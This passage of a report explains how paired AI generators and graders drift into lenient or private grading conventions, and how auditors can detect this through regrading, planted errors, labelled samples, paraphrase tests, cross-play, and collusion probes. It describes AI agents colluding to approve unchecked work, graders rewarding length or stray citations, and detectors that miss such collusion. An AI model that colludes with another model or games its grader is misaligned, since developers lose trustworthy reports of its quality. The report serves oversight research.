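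### Why codes that are hard to learn die out

Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, defines iterated learning as acquiring a behaviour by watching others who acquired it the same way. Children learn language like this, from a small sample of what they will later need to say. Only regular codes survive this bottleneck, because learners can work out phrases they have never heard. Someone who knows "cyan" and "pentagon" understands "cyan pentagon" without having heard it before. If every coloured shape had its own unrelated name, each learner would have to hear every name, and any name that one generation missed would be lost.

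A private convention made of hundreds of arbitrary signals should therefore fade as new learners replace old ones, but a convention such as "long answers are good" should survive because a learner can pick it up from a handful of examples.

Kirby and two colleagues ran an experiment in 2008 in which people learned random labels for 27 moving shapes. Each person saw half of the labels and then named all 27 shapes, and those answers became the next person's lesson. After ten generations, some languages had as few as two words left, although the researchers had expected separate syllables for colour, shape and movement to emerge. These languages were very easy to learn but nearly useless for telling the shapes apart, just as a grading system would be nearly useless if it called every essay "good".

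The outcome changed when pairs of people learned each language and then had to use it to pick out scenes for each other. Their labels developed one part for shape and another for texture. When the same pair played throughout, with no new learners, it largely kept its random starting labels. The labels became regular because new people had to learn them, and stayed informative because pairs had to use them in the game. Neither pressure turned the labels into English, and neither would make a model's grades accurate.

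### A chain that forgets where it began

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such a chain of learners preserves. Their learners start with a prior, the probability they give each language before hearing anything, and update it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner starts with a prior of 0.6 for A. The previous speaker gives the learner one example, which has a 10 per cent chance of looking like the other language. After an example that looks like A, the learner's probability for A is

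$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = 0.931$$

After an example that looks like B, it is 0.143. The learner then picks a language at random with these probabilities. A learner taught by an A speaker adopts A with probability $0.9 \times 0.931 + 0.1 \times 0.143 = 0.852$, and one taught by a B speaker does so with probability 0.222. If $x_t$ is the chance that generation $t$ speaks A, then

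$$x_{t+1} = 0.852\,x_t + 0.222\,(1 - x_t)$$

| Generation | Chance of A if the first speaker used A | Chance of A if the first speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 85% | 22% |
| 2 | 76% | 36% |
| 5 | 64% | 54% |
| 10 | 60% | 59% |

Both columns settle at 60 per cent, which is the prior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of this kind converge to the prior in general. The amount of teaching affects only how fast they converge. With five examples per generation, a chain that began with B would have only a 17 per cent chance of speaking A after ten generations.

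Now let A mean "call long essays good" and B mean "judge the quality". Whether the first grader went by length or judged quality, its influence fades along the chain, and 60 per cent of later graders go by length because the learners are inclined that way. If a teacher who always judges quality trained a randomly chosen tenth of the learners, the share going by length would fall only to 51 per cent.

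In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) describe the end state of iterated learning as one in which learners are taught nothing they don't already know. They prove that making each lesson slightly longer than the last can prevent this. A developer could use longer lessons to preserve an honest standard of grading, but longer lessons would preserve a private convention just as well.

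### When learners pick the likeliest answer

The 60 per cent figure depends on learners choosing a language at random, in proportion to how probable they think each one is. If they always choose the one they think more probable, a slight preference can have a large effect. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths used mathematical and computer models to show this for a very small bias towards regular languages.

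The two-language chain with two examples per learner shows why. When both examples look like B, the learner chooses B. When they conflict, they cancel out, and the learner chooses A because of its prior. A learner taught by an A speaker ends up with B only if both examples mislead, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A learner taught by a B speaker ends up with A if at least one example misleads, which happens 19 per cent of the time. In the long run, A's share is $0.19/(0.19 + 0.01) = 95$ per cent.

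| Prior for A | Long-run share, choosing at random | Long-run share, choosing the likelier language |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 95% |

In the last column, the size of the preference makes no difference, as Kirby also reports for the model of regular and irregular languages. The preference affects what learners choose only when the evidence doesn't decide it. With a single example per generation, learners would follow it, and A's share would be 50 per cent.

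A bias that a developer measures once and finds small could still grow in later models. If each generation trains on its predecessor's most likely outputs, a barely noticeable preference for long answers in one model could become the norm.

### Copying the teacher, but not for long

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, turned the bottleneck into a training method for models that already speak a human language. They used Lee and colleagues' translation game, in which two networks take French captions through English into German. Each round has four steps:

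1. Copy the current pair of networks, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the game for a limited time. Its German improves, and its English begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher translate French captions, and briefly train the student's French-to-English network to copy the results.
4. Hold that network fixed while the student's English-to-German network adjusts to it. The student then starts the next round.

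The student already knows English at the start of each round, so it doesn't have to learn the language from the teacher's sample. In a short lesson, it picks up the teacher's odd new habits less easily than patterns that recur across many sentences. Lu and colleagues checked this with a separate language model, which in most rounds assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the English of the teacher it had just copied.

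A test in a simpler signalling game supports the explanation. When students matched the teacher's full word probabilities instead of copying only its chosen words, longer training made their language worse, because a student that learns more thoroughly from a drifted teacher inherits more of its drift.

In the translation game, the English started at 29.4 BLEU and the German at 15.7.

| Training | Change in German | Change in English |
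|---|---|---|
| French-to-English network frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Both networks trained on the game | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | About 0 |

The method preserved the English and still produced better German than unconstrained training, but it limited drift only while it was running. When the researchers switched to ordinary game training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score began to fall at once, because the reward still favoured drift and the repeated copying was no longer undoing it.

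The student's sentences became more fluent, but an image model did not get better at matching them to the right picture. All the measures were automatic, so they could miss drift in which a fluent, true sentence means something extra to the partner.

The main alternative, supervised self-play, mixes human translations into the game training. With a low weight on the human text, the English drifted. With the highest weight, the English was slightly better than under seeded iterated learning, but the German was 3.6 points worse. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), found that the English under supervised self-play suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and that giving the human text more weight only delayed the collapse.

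The collapse came when the updates that improved the game score began to point in the opposite direction from those that fitted the human text. The two may have conflicted because the human text came from a general translation set while the game used picture captions, though the researchers say the exact mechanism is unclear. Networks trained with seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but they became worse at predicting how people had translated the captions, perhaps because they never saw human text again.

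The combined method adds human text to the teacher's training, and the student still copies the teacher. It avoided the collapse and had the best English score of the methods compared. It also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though not as well as supervised self-play. Adding human text therefore improved a method that already relied on new learners.

### Language models that learn from their own outputs

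In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the Bayesian theory to large language models. They proved that, under its assumptions, a long enough chain settles on a belief that the learners' prior favours, at least over similar beliefs. If each generation must also pass a check, the chain settles on a favoured belief among those the check allows.

The researchers tested this with a puzzle about which of five objects turn on a light. A model read eight examples, wrote down a rule and used it to invent new examples for the next generation. They planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The eight original examples did not settle whether the screen could turn on the light.

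In some runs, the model checked its own rule against the original examples. In others, a program checked it and reported which examples the rule failed to explain.

| Check on each generation | GPT-3.5: original examples explained | GPT-3.5: final rules with the planted belief | Claude 3 Haiku: original examples explained | Claude 3 Haiku: final rules with the planted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
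| None | 4.8 of 8 | 70% | 6.4 of 8 | 90% |
| The model's own review | 7.0 of 8 | 40% | 7.0 of 8 | 60% |
| A program | 7.7 of 8 | 80% | 7.5 of 8 | 90% |

Without a check, later generations could no longer explain the examples the chain had started from. The checking program fixed most of that, but 80 to 90 per cent of the final rules still contained the planted belief, since no example could contradict it. Ren and colleagues treated the belief as correct for this experiment, but a false one would have passed the same check. Ground truth corrects a chain only on the points it covers, and the models' shared leanings determine the result on the rest.

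In the second experiment, which is closer to mutual grading, Llama-2-7B trained over many rounds on its own answers, ranked for helpfulness by another language model. As training went on, the answers grew well beyond the length that ordinary training from feedback produced. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but a stronger instruction hurt it substantially. This remedy works only if the developer knows which cue to suppress. Ren and colleagues also note that methods in which one model evaluates another do not directly fit the theory's assumptions, so the theorem is only a guide for mutual grading.

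In a more recent experiment, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a new learner in every generation. They trained ten generations of LLaMA-2-7B, each starting from the same original weights and learning from 50,000 passages written by the previous generation, so only the text carried anything forward. They scored how consistently the model used similar sentence structures for similar meanings.

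| Text passed to the next generation | Structure score at the start | At generation 3 | At generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| The best 70 per cent, chosen by an outside model | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Keeping a random 70 per cent gave a score of 0.33 at generation 10, hardly better than keeping everything. Copying made the language more regular at first, as it did in the human chains, but later the structure broke down. By generation 10, the rarest quarter of constructions had kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. A second set of chains began with artificially regular text and a score of 0.52, but also ended at 0.33. This fits the theory, in which a chain's starting point eventually stops affecting the result.

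The outside model chose passages by testing whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they contradicted themselves and whether they survived summarising. Selecting useful passages preserved the structure, but just cutting the amount of text did not. However, the outside model was larger than the learners and did not train on their outputs. The experiment didn't test mutual grading, where the model that selects the text changes along with the model that writes it.

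*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that this kind of decline is more than a loss of quality, because repeated copying gradually moves the text toward what models prefer and away from what people prefer. The length experiment is a clear example.

### Changing partners

Developers can also keep the same models and rotate the pairings. Lazaridou and Baroni describe pairs of networks that used different codes for the same meanings, depending on which network sent the message. They cite a 2019 study by Laura Graesser, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela in which adding a third agent was enough to produce one shared code. When two communities of agents came into contact, they developed a mixed code that was simpler than either original. However, a code shared by a whole group can still be unreadable to outsiders.

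Suppose a speaker starts using "tree" to mean the ground. A single listener hears the new usage in every round. If ten listeners take turns, each hears it a tenth as often, so the group learns it more slowly but can still learn it. Adding speakers protects against this better than adding listeners, because a listener that hears nine others use "tree" normally has little reason to adopt the tenth speaker's meaning.

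Including a listener that reads only English and never learns gives English an advantage over a private code. Suppose one listener in ten is frozen in this way. Once the other nine have adapted to the speaker's code, a speaker using English earns full reward in every round, while one using a swapped code earns it in nine rounds out of ten. The advantage disappears if the speaker can recognise the frozen listener and use English only with that one. The frozen listener also won't bring a group that has already switched back to English, because a speaker that returned to English by itself would succeed with only one listener in ten.

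The outcome also depends on the starting point when new graders learn from several existing ones. Suppose the learners with a prior of 0.6 for grading by length each see five examples. If one randomly chosen grader supplies all five, the share of the population that grades by length still settles at 60 per cent. Now suppose five different graders supply one example each, and the learner assumes that they all follow the same rule. If fewer than about 44 per cent of the population grade by length at the start, that share falls to 3 per cent and the rest grade honestly. If more than 44 per cent do, it rises to 98 per cent.

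Rotation does not provide this protection when every model starts with the same bias. A verifier that slightly favours long answers will reward them from any generator, and so will the next verifier. The whole group then drifts towards longer answers, and tests between its members do not detect the drift.

Differences between models help only if the models are biased in different directions. In the one-example chain, if half the learners have a prior of 0.6 for length and half have 0.4, their preferences cancel out and length settles at 50 per cent. If the priors are 0.6 and 0.8, it settles at about 71 per cent, so the mixture is still biased. Most models of iterated learning give all learners the same prior, and how mixed communities behave is still an open question. Using models from different companies may not provide opposing biases, because Hossain and colleagues found that frontier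 judges' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one.

A newcomer can also learn the old habit from the partner it was meant to correct. This happened in Cahyono's verification game while the reward continued. Collusion returned less often when both partners were new.

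## How can an auditor tell drift from real improvement?

No remedy for drift works every time, so a developer still has to check the trained pair. An auditor can't tell drift from real improvement by the partner score, because it rises both when the answers improve and when the grading becomes more lenient. The auditor can start with records the training run already produces, then move on to tests that need human labels or extra training runs.

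### Watch the grades

A fast-rising approval rate, a shrinking spread of grades and scores that rise with output length are warning signs of drift. If approval rises from 60 to 95 per cent, the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail grades falls from 0.49 to 0.22. This happens when a grader comes to approve almost everything regardless of quality (always-yes collapse), but also when a generator masters its task.

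Regrading old answers helps an auditor tell drift from real improvement. Suppose the grader passed 60 per cent of a batch before training and now passes 80 per cent of the same batch. The answers haven't changed, so the extra 20 points come from a change in the grader. This check misses cases where the grader has started rewarding a phrase that only the newer answers contain.

Average grades can also look normal while the grading is useless. In the essay game, graders call half the essays good whether they grade honestly or by length. The only differences are that graders who go by length agree with each other more often and that their grades correlate with length. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) similarly argues that two firms' bidding agents can coordinate without exchanging messages if they share a foundation model, and that audits of price levels can't detect it.

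An auditor can fit a simple model that predicts grades from surface features such as length and the number of headings. If its predictions become much more accurate over the course of the AI models' training, the grader may have come to rely on those features. Length can also be a sign of quality, if better answers need more explanation. The test also misses any cues the auditor didn't include.

### Plant known errors

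The auditor takes answers known to be correct, inserts one error into a copy of each, and counts how many of the altered copies the grader approves.

| Version of the answer | Approved before training | Approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct original | 90% | 98% |
| With a harmless edit | 89% | 97% |
| With a planted error | 20% | 75% |

The difference between the originals and the planted errors has shrunk from 70 points to 23, which is a bad result. The originals help detect a grader that rejects everything, and the harmless edits show whether the grader reacts to any edit at all. Dingeto included a similar control in the audit of activation descriptions, measuring how much the score changed after edits that should not have mattered.

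If a grader approves none of $n$ planted errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its approval rate for such errors is about $3/n$, or 5 per cent for sixty errors. The limit applies only to the kind of error planted, and natural errors may be harder to spot. It also helps to plant the errors in the generator's latest answers, since a grader may be more lenient with the generator's current style than with a textbook solution.

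### Label a random sample

Labelling a random sample of current outputs measures quality directly, so it can reveal the effect of a cue that nobody suspected. If the accuracy is $a$ and the sample has $n$ items, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is 7.8 points with 100 labels, 5 points with 250 and 2.5 points with 1,000. The total number of outputs has little effect on the margin unless the sample includes a large share of them.

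A partner score that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls is a sign of drift. Comparing two stages of training takes more labels than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. With 250 labels at each stage, the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points, so a fall in accuracy from 66 to 55 per cent would exceed it but a fall from 66 to 63 would not. Using the same questions at both stages usually narrows the margin.

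The sample has to come from all the current outputs, including those the grader rejected, and the people labelling it should not see the grades. The sample can still miss rare failures. If a trick appears in 1 per cent of outputs, a sample of 250 has an 8 per cent chance of containing no examples of it.

### Paraphrase and grade again

An auditor can also have another model rewrite each answer without changing its claims, then compare the grades for the two versions. The rewriting takes little effort, but someone has to check that it preserved the meaning.

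A large drop in approval after paraphrasing suggests that the grade depended partly on the original wording. Paraphrasing affects most graders a little, so the auditor should repeat the test with a copy of the grader saved before training. If approval falls by 2 points with the old grader and 20 with the current one, most of the dependence on wording developed during training.

The auditor can also make the opposite edit, keeping the headings, stock phrases and length of an answer but removing the argument. If the grade barely changes, it depended little on the argument.

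Paraphrasing misses conventions in the content, such as the writer's use of "market" to mean a forest. It also misses a preference for length if the paraphrase is as long as the original, so some paraphrases should be much shorter or longer.

### Swap partners between training runs

Cross-play needs no labels, but it needs other systems to pair with, which usually means extra training runs. The idea comes from research on how separately trained agents can cooperate the first time they meet, including *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020).

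In a simple example, two players each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Agents from different runs have usually settled on different levers, so when paired they earn only $1/9 \approx 0.11$ on average. This failure can't be seen in the training score, which is perfect.

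Their solution, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner whose interchangeable options have new labels in every game:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' strategies, $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $J$ is the average reward. Choosing one of the nine levers now gives an average reward of 0.11, so both agents learn to choose the one that gives 0.9. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners. The method requires a list of the interchangeable options, which would be hard to write for the phrases and layouts of an essay. Swapping partners is therefore an easier test for language models.

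Suppose a developer trains three generator–grader pairs from different random seeds, then has every grader score every generator. These scores are invented.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator 1** | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| **Generator 2** | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| **Generator 3** | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The diagonal holds the scores from training partners and averages 0.92. The other six cells average 0.64. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the gap between these averages as

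$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_i M_{ii} - \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}$$

where $S$ is the number of runs and $M_{ij}$ is the score in row $i$ and column $j$. The gap here is 0.28, so 0.28 of the 0.92 belongs to the pairing and disappears when the partner changes.

A generally harsh grader can't explain this gap. Each grader supplies a third of the diagonal cells and a third of the others, so its harshness lowers both averages equally. A weak generator also lowers both averages equally, for the same reason.

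A single outside grader may give low scores simply because it is bad at grading, so the auditor should first test it on answers of known quality. If it approves 90 per cent of good answers and 15 per cent of bad ones, but only 64 per cent of the audited pair's answers, poor grading is unlikely to explain the low score. When Dingeto swapped reconstructors, the new one passed a similar check because it still used the true claims.

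Wolski and colleagues also tested how different the runs need to be. They trained agents with 22 versions of one algorithm, using eight random seeds each, and discarded 11 versions whose agents did poorly even with their own partners. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another. Changing the seed was therefore about as demanding a test as changing the implementation, at least in one game with one training method. But three of the eight seeds in one version produced noticeably weaker agents, so a table of only three runs could be misleading.

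### When every grader makes the same mistake

A small gap doesn't show that the grading is right. If all three pairs share a bias towards long answers, every cell in the table could be 0.92, with a gap of zero, even if only half the answers were correct.

Outside graders from another model family are a better test, because different models tend to make different choices, as Tan and colleagues found. But models from different companies also share errors, so even a varied panel could approve the same wrong answers. In this example, human labels on a sample of 250 would expose the problem by showing accuracy near 50 per cent.

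### Detectors that read messages and activations

Some researchers look for collusion in the agents' messages or activations instead of their scores. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. The researchers trained the probes on four-agent committees in which two agents had private instructions to steer a vote.

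The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random collusive case above a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The last column gives results from the verification game, where nobody tells the agents to approve unchecked work.

| Detector | Instructed collusion, committee votes | Instructed collusion, other tasks | Uninstructed approval |
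|---|---|---|---|
| Probes in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.49–0.73 |
| Label-free method | 0.92 | 0.52 | Not reported |
| Probe trained with harder honest examples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The 0.73 for other tasks is an average over four models. A detector with a high AUROC can still have limited practical use. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent of honest runs, the best method caught 38 per cent of the collusive runs on the other tasks. The probes did much better on a card game with hidden signals, where the best method for each model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99.

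*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) introduces the label-free method. It translates activations into words the model is disposed to say, then looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the group. The method assumes that honest agents have the same role, but a generator and a grader have different roles. It also needs other agents for comparison, so it can't be applied to a single pair.

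The third detector comes from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), which casts doubt on the high scores in the first column. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused. A probe trained by the published method could not tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own probe could, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model read. The probes had mostly detected the instruction to collude, and a pair of models that drifts during training receives no such instruction.

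In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into the agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. Their probe distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). At its usual alarm threshold, however, it also flagged 21 per cent of the runs with honestly trained agents, so the threshold would need resetting. The hidden goal, to push a chosen option against the evidence, is also quite different from a gradually growing preference for long answers.

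Reading the messages has given mixed results too. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in a larger group a private channel. A language-model judge rated the pair's messages from 0 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with the pair's actions. Without instructions to collude, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the group in 11 of 19 models, but the judge's rating rose by a point or more in only two. About half the models might show some advantage by chance, so 11 is weak evidence of collusion. When the researchers told the pair to favour itself, each measure rose in 15 models.

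*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reports that agents in the verification game put collusive reasoning into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, according to an AI judge that read their verdicts and private notes. But Mohsin and Rahman say that the agents collude openly in their messages, and found that a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.89 on other recordings of the game. Both findings could be true if agents openly agree to accept a summary but don't describe this as a joint plan to break the rule. An auditor may therefore learn more by searching for the specific shortcut than by asking a judge whether the agents are colluding.

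### One training run, audited

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a generator and a grader on unlabelled questions about building regulations. The grader's approval rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and an auditor runs the tests.

| Test (invented data) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Current answers approved | 60% | 90% |
| Saved old answers approved | 60% | 64% |
| Planted wrong figures approved | 12% | 14% |
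| Correct answers in a labelled sample of 250 | 60% | 70% |
| Current answers approved after paraphrasing | 59% | 74% |
| Current answers approved by graders from other runs | Not tested | 74% |

The first three rows look like real improvement. The grader is only slightly more lenient with old answers, it still rejects nearly all the planted errors, and its grades do not correlate with answer length.

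Accuracy on the labelled sample has risen by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the generator has probably improved. But approval has risen by 30 points, and better accuracy doesn't explain most of that increase.

Approval falls by 16 points when the answers are paraphrased, and by the same amount when graders from other runs are used. Those graders approve 93 per cent of answers that building inspectors wrote, so they are not simply too strict. The auditor then reads the answers whose approval fell most after paraphrasing and finds that many end by citing a regulation, often an irrelevant one. The paraphrases had moved the citation from the end into the body of the answer.

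The planted errors didn't reveal this habit because the auditor had put them into the inspectors' answers, which don't end with an irrelevant citation. When the auditor adds one to the end of 100 wrong answers, the grader approves 70 of them. The developer labels these answers as wrong, adds them to the grader's training data and resumes training from an earlier checkpoint. The next audit will need a new random sample because the pair could settle on a different cue.
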